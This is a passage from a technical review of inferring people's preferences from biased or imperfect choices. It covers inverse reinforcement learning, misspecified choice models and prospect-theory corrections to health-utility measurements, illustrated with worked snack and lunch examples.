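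The grids also did little to test whether a method could tell bias from preference. Shah and colleagues suspect that an observer could do well just by finding the square where the walker ended up, since even a biased walker usually reached the best one. In the doughnut case, however, the woman ends up in the wrong place, so a method that starts by assuming she is nearly optimal would tend to infer that she likes doughnuts.

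Known rewards, where they exist, are a better source of the missing assumption. If a woman does a task only for money, an observer can measure how far she falls short without guessing what she wants. To infer her preferences from her choice of lunch, the observer must then assume that she has the same bias there. Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Lipman and colleagues also needed a version of it when they measured students' loss aversion in gambles over years of life and used the measurement to correct answers about illness.

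### Several imperfect people

Observers might learn more about preferences from many people who fail in different ways. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) doesn't specify a planner, but it requires, for each person, an upper limit ε on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible. It rules out every reward function on which anyone would do worse than her limit allows. The remaining reward functions form the feasible reward set, which can only shrink or stay the same as people are added.

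The researchers tested this on a grid with 20 portals. Each simulated traveller knew how to deal with only one portal, so none was close to optimal, but together they covered all 20. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, where 0 is perfect. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one traveller to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard maximum-entropy method, which favours whatever people do most often, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

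In a second test, a language model learned from five demonstrators how to score answers to arithmetic tasks. Each demonstrator could use only one of five tools. After learning from all five demonstrators, the model scored a fully correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

The method works when different people get different things right. If all twenty travellers had ignored the same portal, their behaviour would have provided no evidence about how to use it. Adding people therefore helps when people are ignorant of different things, but not when nearly everyone shares the same bias.

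It also depends on the limits, which have to come from somewhere else. The two snack choices show how much they can decide. Treat the woman who orders an apple in advance and takes chocolate on the day as two demonstrators with the same reward function, scaled so that the two snacks' rewards add up to 1. If her advance choice falls short by at most ε₁ and her choice on the day by at most ε₂, then

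−ε₁ ≤ (reward of apple − reward of chocolate) ≤ ε₂.

Suppose the observer assumes that the advance choice is perfect and the choice on the day may be off by up to 0.3. The apple is then at least as good as the chocolate, and better by at most 0.3. If he swaps the limits, the chocolate is at least as good as the apple. The ranking therefore comes entirely from his assumption about when she chooses well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unavailable in practice and suggest tuning them by how well the results perform, but that requires some other measure of performance.

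### People who are still learning what they like

Someone new to a choice makes mistakes because she doesn't yet know which options she likes. A new user of a film service, for example, might try several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences if he sees what she does but not how much she enjoys it.

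They first assume only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average shortfall per choice, compared with the best fixed policy, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn her favourite action in each state by predicting that she will repeat what she did last time. In general, he can't learn more than that. The proof uses someone who picks the same option every time, like the man with his tea. The man might get 1 from tea and 0 from coffee, or 0.5 from each. Always choosing tea gives him zero regret either way, so any estimate of these values must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one case, however long the observer watches. An assistant that has only learned his favourite has no basis for choosing between coffee and water when the tea runs out.

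The observer can infer more under stronger assumptions. If she is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth, the observer can count how often she takes each option and work back from the frequencies to the rewards. Her early experiments distort the counts, but their influence fades as she makes more choices. If her own errors add up to no more than roughly the square root of the number of choices, the average error in the inferred rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to one over that square root, so a hundred times as many choices make it about ten times smaller. The guarantee is weaker if she rarely takes some options, and the observer has to know β.

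Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann assumption does not capture people's limited ability to reason, because under it the learner's estimates eventually become perfect. Even the no-regret assumption is strong for anyone worried about bias, because it implies that whatever the learner settles on is best for her. If she settles on a doughnut every day, she must like doughnuts best under this assumption, which rules out the possibility that they are a lasting temptation.

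### False beliefs and failures to optimise

People also choose badly because they are wrong about the facts. Suppose coffee is worth 10 to a woman and tea 6, but she thinks the coffee machine has a 50% chance of working. Ordering coffee is then worth 5 to her on average, so she orders tea. An observer who assumes she knows the machine always works will conclude that coffee is worth less than 6 to her. Her choices depend on the product of a belief and a value, and many combinations give the same product.

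Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded behaviour, without a model of what leads to what, implicitly rely on the same assumption. If the reward is known, an analyst can instead infer beliefs from choices. In a study of professional tennis, Anderson and colleagues could reasonably assume that servers want to win the game. By limiting the form that servers' beliefs could take, they were able to infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They attribute poor serving strategies to distorted beliefs.

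A false belief and a failure to optimise can lead to the same choice. A tennis player who serves too rarely to her opponent's weak side may not realise how weak it is, or she may know but fail to work out how often to serve there. If an analyst knows the reward and assumes that the player optimises, only false beliefs can explain a bad serve. Rawat and Rust note that there is still little work on how to infer the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on how to tell these two causes apart.

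An observer who assumes the wrong bias can also infer the wrong values. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because of a false belief about how long the work takes. An observer who models this behavior as hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

Independent evidence about beliefs can be easy to get. The student could write down a forecast before starting, the tennis player could estimate her chances on each side, and someone could tell the coffee drinker that the machine is working and see what she orders. Using this evidence still requires an assumption, because a strange enough planner could make people misreport their beliefs. But the assumption that people mostly report simple beliefs honestly is much easier to defend than one about what they ought to want,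 and other people can check a stated forecast against the facts.

### How far the impossibility reaches consistency corrections

The theorem does not refute correction toward consistency, because it allows any planner, while an analyst who corrects choices allows only a narrow family, such as prospect theory with a few parameters or Seror's mixture of an unbiased choice and a default. Neither family includes the anti-rational planner. But the analyst then makes the normative assumption by choosing the family, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no amount of choice data could justify that assumption on its own.

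Consistency alone can't determine the direction of a preference, because reversing a consistent ranking gives another consistent ranking. Correction methods avoid this problem by assuming something about what people want. Tests based on GARP check whether choices fit a utility function that rises with quantity, which assumes that more rice is better than less. The standard gamble sets full health at 1 and death at 0 before anyone answers a question. These assumptions are known rewards of the kind that Shah and colleagues used, and few people would object to them.

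The assumptions about bias are easier to dispute. When several bias parameters make choices equally consistent, as with the shopper's two budgets, Seror's rule picks the weakest bias. This is a version of the assumption that people are close to optimal, and it will understate the bias when it is in fact large.

Corrections with outside parameters handle this problem better, because they don't infer both the bias and the preference from the same choices. People can still dispute whether the parameters carry over and whether the analyst has the right reference point, but researchers can investigate both. They can't investigate in the same way whether expected utility is the right standard. The people in Slovic and Tversky's study did not agree on that, so an analyst who applies a correction that reverses their answers is taking a side in the disagreement.

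The theorem only partly supports those who doubt that people have latent preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer couldn't infer a single ranking from behaviour alone, even if the person had one. A woman may well have a settled preference for tea that no record of her orders could prove. But someone who corrects her choices toward consistency can't cite the consistent result as evidence that the preference was there all along, because an analyst with enough freedom to choose the planner could have produced that result whether or not the preference existed.

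### What evidence would settle a real case

In some cases, one more fact is enough to separate preference from bias. The cyclist who avoids a quiet lane may dislike it or not know about it, so a navigation app can show it to her and suggest it a few times. If she starts using it, her earlier routes reflected ignorance of the lane. If she tries it and goes back to the main road, that is good evidence that she prefers the road. This inference assumes that she chooses reasonably among routes she knows, which hardly anyone would dispute.

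Explaining the snack reversal needs more evidence. The first test is to ask the woman, when she orders the apple, what she expects to choose on the day. If she correctly predicts the chocolate, false beliefs about her own future choice don't explain the reversal. The second is to vary the delay while keeping her hunger and the snacks the same. If the reversal comes and goes with the delay, that points to discounting rather than a change in what her body needs. The third is to measure her discounting where the reward is not in dispute, for instance by letting her choose between ten minutes of a dull task today and twelve minutes next week. If she puts off the task but picks the shorter one when asked in advance about two later dates a week apart, the size of that reversal gives an estimate of b that doesn't depend on how much she likes chocolate.

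These three results would show how large the effect is and whether it comes from beliefs, hunger or delay, but not that it is an error, since someone could accept all three and still trust the choice made on the day.

Suppose a woman chooses an apple a week ahead but takes chocolate at the counter. Which choice to trust matters only if her judgement about what she wants also changes, so the observer should ask her at both times. If she says at the counter, with the chocolate in her hand, that she would rather be someone who took the apple, her judgement hasn't changed, and an assistant ordering for her has a good reason to order the apple. If she defends the apple a week ahead and the chocolate at the counter, better data on her choices won't settle the question, and whoever sets up the assistant has to decide which of her judgements it will follow.

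## What a wrong choice model does to the inference

An observer can only approximate how a person chooses, even with good evidence about her beliefs and biases. Some errors in the choice model leave the inferred preference ranking unchanged, but others reverse it.

Suppose a woman is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and an apple is worth 1 more to her than a chocolate bar. She takes the apple about 73% of the time. If an observer wrongly assumes that β = 2, he divides the log-odds of her choice by 2 and infers a difference in value of 0.5. He underestimates how much she prefers the apple but still ranks it first.

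Now suppose the canteen displays the chocolate at the front, which lowers the apple's relative appeal by 1.5 without changing what either snack is worth to her. She chooses as if the apple were worth 0.5 less than the chocolate, so she takes the apple about 38% of the time. An observer who knows β but ignores the display concludes that she values the chocolate more.

If the observer assumes a value β̂ and leaves out an effect of size f, then

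inferred difference = (β/β̂) × (true difference − f).

Using the wrong β in the Boltzmann formula changes only the scale of the inferred differences in value, but leaving out an effect that favors the worse option reverses the ranking whenever that effect is larger than the true difference. The formula fits the choice frequencies perfectly in both cases, so a good fit doesn't show that the inferred ranking is correct.

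### Which errors leave the ranking intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when choices come in sequence. They treat a choice model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer assumes the model f, but the person follows g. If her true reward function is R*, he sees the policy g(R*) and infers a reward function R′ that would have produced it under his own model:

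f(R′) = g(R*).

The model f is *robust* to g if R′ is equivalent to R* whenever this equation holds. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires R′ and R* to have the same best policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They also require f to meet the chosen standard when f is correct, and to be able to produce any policy that g can produce. They assume unlimited data, so none of the errors come from small samples.

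They tested the three choice models that most IRL methods use. One assumes optimal choice and another Boltzmann-rational choice. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that a person maximises her discounted reward plus α times the unpredictability of her choices. Such a person favours plans that leave room for mistakes, so she might take a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with connections she could miss.

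| Assumed choice model | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole order right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong α |

For the Boltzmann model, the weaker standard requires that in every state s

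the most probable actions under g(R) = the actions with the highest Q*(s, a),

where Q* is the long-run value of an action if she chooses perfectly afterwards. This covers many kinds of erratic behaviour, but not a bias that makes her choose a worse option most often. It also has to hold for every reward function she might have. A display effect of 0.5 would leave the apple ahead in the earlier example, at 62%, but would reverse the ranking of two snacks that differed by only 0.3. A fixed display effect of any size therefore fails.

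The stricter standard matters when the best option runs out. Suppose a woman likes apples best, then pears, then chocolate, and takes the best snack she notices. She always notices the chocolate, but she notices the apple on 60% of visits and, independently, the pear on 20%. She then takes the apple 60% of the time, the chocolate 32% and the pear 8%. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann formula ranks the apple first, which is correct, but he also ranks chocolate above pears. When the apples run out, he gives her chocolate, though she would prefer a pear.

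A more realistic choice model might not be robust to many more errors. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate consider models in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward and any policy is possible if it gives every action some chance of being taken. If such a model recovers the order of policies, its predictions must also depend on some feature of the reward function that doesn't affect the order. The natural candidate is the overall scale of the rewards, which is why a wrong β or α does no harm.

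### Small errors in discounting or in the environment

An observer also needs to know how heavily a person discounts the future and what her actions lead to. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that an error in either can give the wrong best policies, but they presumed that a small error would give a similar reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they tested this and found that even a small error may not give a similar one.

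The distance d between two reward functions is calculated by first removing the parts of each that can't affect the order of policies, such as reward moved from one moment to another. What is left of each is scaled to length 1, and d is half the straight-line distance between the two. It is 0 if the reward functions put policies in the same order and 1 if they put them in opposite orders. If d is small, choosing policies by one reward function loses little reward as measured by the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies under that second function.

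A choice model f is now ε-robust to g if d(R′, R*) ≤ ε whenever f(R′) = g(R*), with the same side conditions as before. For the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, this holds exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t is a change to the reward function that never moves it by more than ε. In other words, the person's bias must look like a slight change in her values.

An error in the discount factor does not meet this condition. If the observer assumes δ₁ and the person uses a different δ₂, none of the three models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close δ₁ and δ₂ are. This holds whenever her actions affect what happens next. The paper describes reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated. By its formula, perpendicular reward functions are about 0.71 apart, but 0.5 is still large because it is the distance between any real preference and complete indifference.

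The woman who packs her lunch shows how this can happen. If packing is a chore that costs her 2 and a packed lunch is worth 5 more than a bought one, her discount factor of 0.9 makes packing better by −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she packs on about 92% of evenings. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89. He looks for a reward c for packing and an advantage x of the packed lunch that satisfy

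c + 0.89·x = 2.5.

One solution is c = −2 and x = 5.06, which is almost right. Another is c = 269.5 and x = −300, which would mean that she loves packing lunch and hates eating it. With her real discount factor, the second solution makes packing worse than not packing by 270 − 269.5 = 0.5. An assistant that planned with this reward function and the correct discount factor would tell her not to pack. If it planned with 0.89 instead, the two errors would cancel and its advice would be right, at least while her lunches stayed the same.

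If the observer assumed a discount factor of 0.899, x would have to be below −2,500 to reverse the advice. A smaller error in the discount factor therefore requires a more extreme reward to reverse the advice, but such a reward always exists if the observer puts no limit on rewards. If he could rule out any x below −20 or above 20, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the value of packing by at most 0.2, which is too little to matter here.

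Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors about the environment. For example, suppose a person is walking on an icy grid. When she tries to step right, she lands with equal probability on the square to her right or on either of the two squares diagonally to her right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any rightward move and −1 for any leftward move. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the opposite values for leftward moves. On ice, both give an average of 1 for a step to the right, so she behaves the same under both. On dry ground, the first makes her go right and the second makes her go left. An observer who mistakes the ice for dry ground will conclude that she wants to go right, even if she has the second reward function.

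Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also have large effects on the inference. With β = 1, someone who prefers the apple by 0.02 takes it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers the chocolate by 0.02 takes the apple 49.5% of the time. An observer who is wrong about the frequency by one percentage point can therefore mistake one preference for its opposite. Skalse and Abate don't find this case very worrying, because few people are so close to indifferent about everything. But they prove that the problem remains even if every possible reward function has the same overall size, because most of that size can come from parts of the function that don't affect behaviour.

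These are all worst-case results, so one pair of strange reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer might avoid the problem by considering only plausible reward functions, provided the true one is among them. A restriction of this kind is why an unknown discount rate did less harm in the earlier case of the woman who set out for a salad and stopped for a doughnut. The observer gave each food a single value, and the salad ranked higher at every positive rate. The 2024 paper leaves open whether a similar impossibility result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

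### When the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their setting, the reward function depends on a list of unknown numbers, θ. The observer estimates θ by finding the values that make the person's behaviour most probable under his choice model. They measure the error in that model as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between her real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, which is 0 when the two match.

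In the worst case, a small error in the choice model can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. If actions can vary continuously, then for any choice model, any data and any divergence above 0, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that divergence, but whose rewards the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. For example, someone might set a dial between 0 and 1, and her favourite setting might be close to 0. She also has an odd attraction to a tiny range next to 1, and the observer happens to see her choose a setting in it. He infers that she likes high settings, although her behaviour matches his model almost everywhere else.

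Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the actions in the data. They rule it out with a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. On average over possible data, they then prove that

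squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence at the true θ.

If the condition holds, a choice model that is closer to the person's real behaviour has a smaller upper bound on its error. But even sensible behaviour can break the condition. In one example, going up on a grid is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and it is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence that an error in discounting can cause:

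KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |δ₁ − δ₂| / ((1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)).

The limit shrinks steadily as δ₁ and δ₂ get closer. This result and Skalse and Abate's can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits best and Skalse and Abate don't. In the packed lunch example, if the observer already knows that packing lowers the woman's reward by 2, the only unknown is the advantage of a packed lunch, and assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 gives an estimate of 5.06 instead of 5. If he knows neither number, many pairs fit her behaviour, including some absurd ones. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best fit fails in most real cases. They also criticise strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that nobody has shown to be typical.

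The two pairs of results also measure error differently. Suppose a woman likes an apple more than a chocolate by 0.1, and a display lowers the apple's appeal by 0.2. She chooses the apple 47.5% of the time instead of 52.5%, and the observer infers a difference of −0.1. Hong and colleagues use the squared error, which is only 0.04 here. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is 1, the largest possible, because the observer has reversed the order of the only two options. If he gives her the chocolate, she loses only 0.1, but that is the most she could have lost. Hong and colleagues' measure is therefore better suited to judging the size of the loss, and Skalse and Abate's to judging what share of the possible benefit is at risk.

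Hong and colleagues' limit can be too loose to help. In one of their simulated grids, a person had five possible actions and the goal was worth 3. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the real one is 0.97, the formula limits the divergence to 500. The unknown reward could only lie between 1 and 4, so the squared error could never exceed 9, and the formula would give a lower limit than that only if c were above about 111. The simulations give better evidence. As the simulated person's short-sightedness or false beliefs moved her behaviour away from the assumed model, the error in the reward grew no faster than the divergence.

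Hong and colleagues also ran a test with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human choice model. They then mixed it with a near-perfect pilot in different proportions to create a series of assumed models. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation program's share of the mix grew.

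The experimenters set the pad's position, so they could check the goal they inferred for real people against the truth, which is rarely possible. Mixing in the true choice model guarantees that each version is closer to it than the last, but researchers usually improve a model by adding one bias at a time, which can make the inference worse. Suppose the apple is better by 1, a display takes 1.5 from its appeal, and a health label adds 1.2. She chooses as if the apple were better by 0.7, and an observer who ignores both influences correctly ranks it first. If he then learns about the label and corrects for it alone, he infers that the apple is worse by 0.5 and ranks the chocolate first.

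This is consistent with the theorem. She takes the apple 67% of the time. Given her true values, the observer who ignores both influences would predict 73%, and the one who corrects for the label would predict 90%. The second model includes one more real influence, but its prediction is further from her behaviour. An observer can't discover this by comparing the two predictions, because he doesn't know her true values. He can only check how well each model fits after he has fitted its rewards to her choices, and here both fit perfectly.

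### Good predictions from the wrong values

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans argue that a method trained only to predict actions can improve its predictions while getting a person's values wrong. They give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with her actual goal could be correct every day, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would make it less accurate than the first model.

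The same thing happens if the systems predict probabilities. Suppose the first system gives a 99% chance to each day of boring work and a 1% chance to what she does on day 100. The second system has to give her actual choices an average probability of about 94.6% to match the first system's overall score. A single revealing day affects the overall score less when the plan is longer.

One objection is that someone who understands a person's goal can also predict finer details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this may help, but note that similar reasoning failed in linguistics. Linguists expected programs that represented sentence structure to predict text better than programs that looked only at the preceding words, but the simpler programs did better. As a possible remedy, Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions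 most closely tied to a person's values, like the one about day 100.

They also simulated what an observer would infer about Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Doing the task lowers her utility by 1, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly each day, so a rational person would either start at once or never start. After six days, an observer who allowed only for random error was very confident that the reward mattered less to her than the effort. When she finally did the task, this observer attributed the whole sequence to random error and returned to roughly the original estimate. An observer who also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care about the reward. If the record had ended on day six, the first observer's conclusion would have stayed wrong.

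Many real records end too early or leave out the part that matters. Internet companies often have short records of many people, and even their long records cover only what people do online. The data may include a student's reading for a class but not the exam or the job it led to. The reading can then look like something she does for its own sake.

Better predictions of people's choices also don't necessarily mean better estimates of what they value. In the pedestrian and highway games that Kim, Jeong and colleagues studied, allowing for players' limited foresight improved the predictions but barely changed the inferred rewards, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the new rewards were closer to what the players valued.

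### Options the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. If he believes she could have done something when she couldn't, he may conclude that she strongly wanted to avoid it.

Suppose an apple is worth 2 to a woman, crisps 1 and nuts 0, and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The shop has apples on only one visit in ten, but the observer thinks it always has them. Over many visits she takes the apple 7% of the time, the crisps 68% and the nuts 25%. He correctly infers that the crisps are worth 1 more to her than the nuts. But he infers that the apple is worth about 1.3 less than the nuts, when it is really worth 2 more.

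Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite as showing that the mistake can be catastrophic. In the snack example, the shop's stock records would help, but the apple's price or a better estimate of β would not. The mistake is harder to find when the limit is in the person's mind. If she didn't notice an apple on the shelf, the records would still show it as available.

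Steinhardt and Evans add that an observer may not know what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot in a video and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is evidence of what he values. Software that labels the blow as an action already relies on an assumption about how his behaviour relates to his values, and more video can't correct that assumption.

### Testing a conclusion against several choice models

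Observers can't eliminate these errors, but they can test which conclusions depend on a particular choice model. Suppose a woman at a canteen takes chocolate 60% of the time, an apple 30% and crisps 10%. The chocolate and crisps are by the till, and the apple is at the back. One observer uses the plain Boltzmann formula with β = 1. A second uses the same formula but adds 1 to the appeal of anything by the till. A third assumes that she takes whichever snack she likes most among those she notices, and has camera evidence that she notices the apple on 30% of visits, the chocolate on 86% and the crisps every time. All three models fit the data, apart from rounding.

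| Choice model | Inferred ranking | Predicted share of apples if the canteen moves them to the till |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Boltzmann | Chocolate, apple, crisps | 30% |
| Boltzmann with a till effect | Apple, chocolate, crisps | 54% |
| Best of what she notices | Apple, chocolate, crisps | 100%, if she now always notices them |

All three models rank the crisps last, so an assistant could stop ordering them. The models rank the apple and the chocolate differently, so the assistant should treat them as unranked and ask her. This gives a partial ranking, as in Bernheim and Rangel's framework, except that here the gaps come from differences between the models as well as from her choices.

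Moving the apples would help separate the models, because their predictions for that case are different. This is a stronger test than holding back some ordinary visits, which all three would predict equally well. The new conditions should resemble those in which the assistant will act. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly magnify small errors in a reward function, so success in one new setting doesn't guarantee success in another.

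Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share a mistake. Every model in the table assumes that the canteen always had all three snacks. If it rarely had crisps, ranking crisps last would be a mistake in all three models. The observer also has to decide which models are plausible enough to include, because if the list included the anti-rational planner, the models would not all agree on any ranking.

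Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred reward functions before using them. Anyone who did so would probably reject the solution in which the woman loves packing lunch and hates eating it. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining IRL with other kinds of data and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward function.

An analyst who corrects stated utilities can use the same test. The woman with back pain stated a utility of 0.85 for living with it, and the prospect-theory correction gave 0.78, 0.65 or 0.57, depending on her reference point. By expected utility, an operation that either cures or kills her is worth having if its risk of death is below 15%, 22%, 35% or 43%, respectively. An operation with a 10% risk is therefore worth having under all four utilities, and one with a 50% risk is worth having under none. Whether an operation with a 25% risk is worth having depends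 on which utility is used, so the analyst shouldn't recommend it based on any one of them.

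## What would show that a correction is right

An analyst can use a choice model to infer that loss aversion and probability weighting influenced an answer, but not to determine whether either was a mistake. The woman with back pain would accept at most a 15% risk of death for a cure, which gives a stated utility of 0.85. Under prospect theory, loss aversion and probability weighting each account for part of that answer, and the analyst can remove one effect without removing the other.

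### Removing one bias at a time

With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, she gives the 85% chance of a cure a weight of 0.654 and the 15% chance of death a weight of 0.217, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. To correct only for loss aversion, the analyst keeps the 2.25 and uses the plain probabilities:

U = 0.85 / (0.85 + 2.25 × 0.15) = 0.85 / 1.1875 ≈ 0.72.

To correct only for probability weighting, he keeps the two weights and counts losses and gains equally:

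U = 0.654 / (0.654 + 0.217) = 0.654 / 0.871 ≈ 0.75.

Correcting for both gives the earlier figure of 0.57. By expected utility, an operation that will either cure or kill her is worth having if her risk of death is at most about 28%, 25% or 43%, respectively.

An analyst might correct only one departure because he thinks the other didn't affect her answer, or because he thinks it did but that she is entitled to it. In the second case, he should remove both to measure how bad the back pain is, and then put back the one she is entitled to when he gives advice. If he puts loss aversion back, the limit is 25%, the same as the 0.75 implies. If he puts probability weighting back, the limit is 36%, not the 28% that the 0.72 implies.

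Both departures have defenders. Loss aversion may be part of what a patient values, and Lipman and colleagues cite an argument by Diecidue and Wakker that probability weighting can reflect a decision to give some outcomes special attention. A patient could reasonably say that she has decided to give the possibility of her own death such attention.

### Agreement between methods

If two methods of measuring the same utility disagree before a correction and agree after it, that is some evidence for the correction. The standard gamble and the time trade-off disagreed until Lipman and colleagues corrected for loss aversion, probability weighting and the uneven value of life years. They also corrected for each of these separately, so we can work out how much each contributed. The table shows the average standard-gamble utility minus the average time-trade-off utility.

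| Corrected for | Mildest state | Middle state | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.128 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.093 | 0.110 | 0.099 |
| Probability weighting only | −0.022 | −0.008 | 0.069 |
| All three departures | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.039 |

Correcting only for loss aversion slightly widens the gap for the two milder states. Correcting only for probability weighting nearly closes it, about as well as the full correction does. The full correction is clearly better only for the worst state. These are differences between group averages, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 shouldn't count for or against a correction. But agreement between the answers supports correcting for probability weighting much more than correcting for loss aversion, which raises the answers to both questions and so explains little of the difference between them.

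Squeezing all the utilities together can also produce agreement, as Lipman and colleagues warned. If an analyst moved every utility 90% of the way to 0.5, all the gaps would shrink to a tenth of their size, a larger reduction than the real correction achieved. The students' data suggest that the real correction did more than squeeze the utilities. It removed between 70% and 86% of the gap between methods but kept about four fifths of the difference between the mildest and worst states. Individual students' utilities for the mildest state also became more spread out, whereas squeezing would have brought them closer together.

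Neither check would detect an error that affects both methods equally. Suppose healthy students greatly overestimate how bad slight problems with walking would be. Their answers to both questions would be too low, and the two methods could give the same wrong number.

### Biases that change with the question

A correction also requires the bias to be about the same size when the analyst measures it as when it affects the answer he wants to correct. This can be checked using the fourfold pattern, a well-known prediction of prospect theory. The theory predicts that people will take risks to pursue unlikely gains or avoid likely losses, and play safe when gains are likely or losses are unlikely.

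Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, tested the pattern with real money and two tasks. In the pricing task, students named the most they would pay to play a gamble, or to avoid one that could lose them money. A random draw then set the price, so they had no reason to misstate their limit. In the choice task, they chose between the same gamble and its average payoff for certain. The table shows the first answers of the 32 students who began with pricing and the 64 who began with choosing.

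| Gamble | Average payoff | Average price | Prediction for the choice | Share who chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $20 | $2 | $4.90 | Gamble | 50% |
| 80% chance of winning $20 | $16 | $12.20 | Sure amount | 56% |
| 10% chance of losing $20 | −$2 | −$5.70 | Sure amount | 69% |
| 80% chance of losing $20 | −$16 | −$12.60 | Gamble | 41% |

In all four cases, the prices fit the pattern but the choices did not. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, with a straight-line utility for money, gives the 80% chance of winning a value of $12.15, almost exactly the average price. Someone who valued the gamble at $12.15 would take a sure $16 instead, but more than half of the students took the gamble. Only 4 of the 64 students made all four choices as predicted, the number expected if they had chosen by coin toss.

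The students later saw all their prices and choices side by side and could change any of them. Most changed something during the experiment, but the conflict between the two tasks remained. It also appeared in a test with 32 new students, in which the choice task resembled the pricing task more closely and included an option for people who didn't care either way.

One explanation is that pricing a gamble is hard, so people use a rule of thumb. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest people may start about halfway between the best and worst outcomes and move a little towards the likelier one. This rule produces the fourfold pattern even in someone who has no unusual attitude to probability. An analyst who measured probability weighting from prices and used it to correct a choice would then be correcting for a bias that did not affect the choice.

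Money experiments cast doubt on loss aversion too. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, asked 177 undergraduates and 94 business students to make 100 choices each between two gambles, and paid each person for one choice picked at random. In some tasks, they gave people money first and described the outcomes as losses from it. Most people based their choices on how much money they would have at the end and ignored whether it was described as a loss. Rank-dependent utility, a model with probability weighting but no reference point or loss aversion, described the choices best. Prospect theory did better when people had earned the money they stood to lose.

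Rank-dependent utility gives 0.65 for the woman with back pain, the same figure as when her reference point is death. In this model, the weights on a gamble's outcomes always add up to 1. Removing only loss aversion gives 0.75, because that calculation still treats death as a loss with its own weighting function, and her two weights add up to only 0.87.

It is unclear how far this result applies to health, because a student can set a $10 loss against the $20 someone has just handed her, but a patient has nothing comparable to set against her own death. The experiment is better evidence against applying a loss-aversion figure from money gambles to medical decisions than against loss aversion in those decisions.

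Parameters can shift even when they are measured for each person and on the same topic. When Lipman and colleagues repeated four of their questions about life years in the same session, the new answers tended to correlate with the old ones, but the average answer changed significantly for three of the four.

Even a perfectly stable parameter wouldn't show that the bias is a mistake. A person's love of chocolate can also be stable, and nobody would correct for it. Stability shows that the analyst has measured the departure from rationality correctly, which he must do to remove it accurately.

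### Asking people to reconsider

The person herself may be able to say whether a departure from rational choice was a mistake. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, found that his own choices between gambles broke its rules. He changed one of the choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Later experiments have tested whether other people react the same way.

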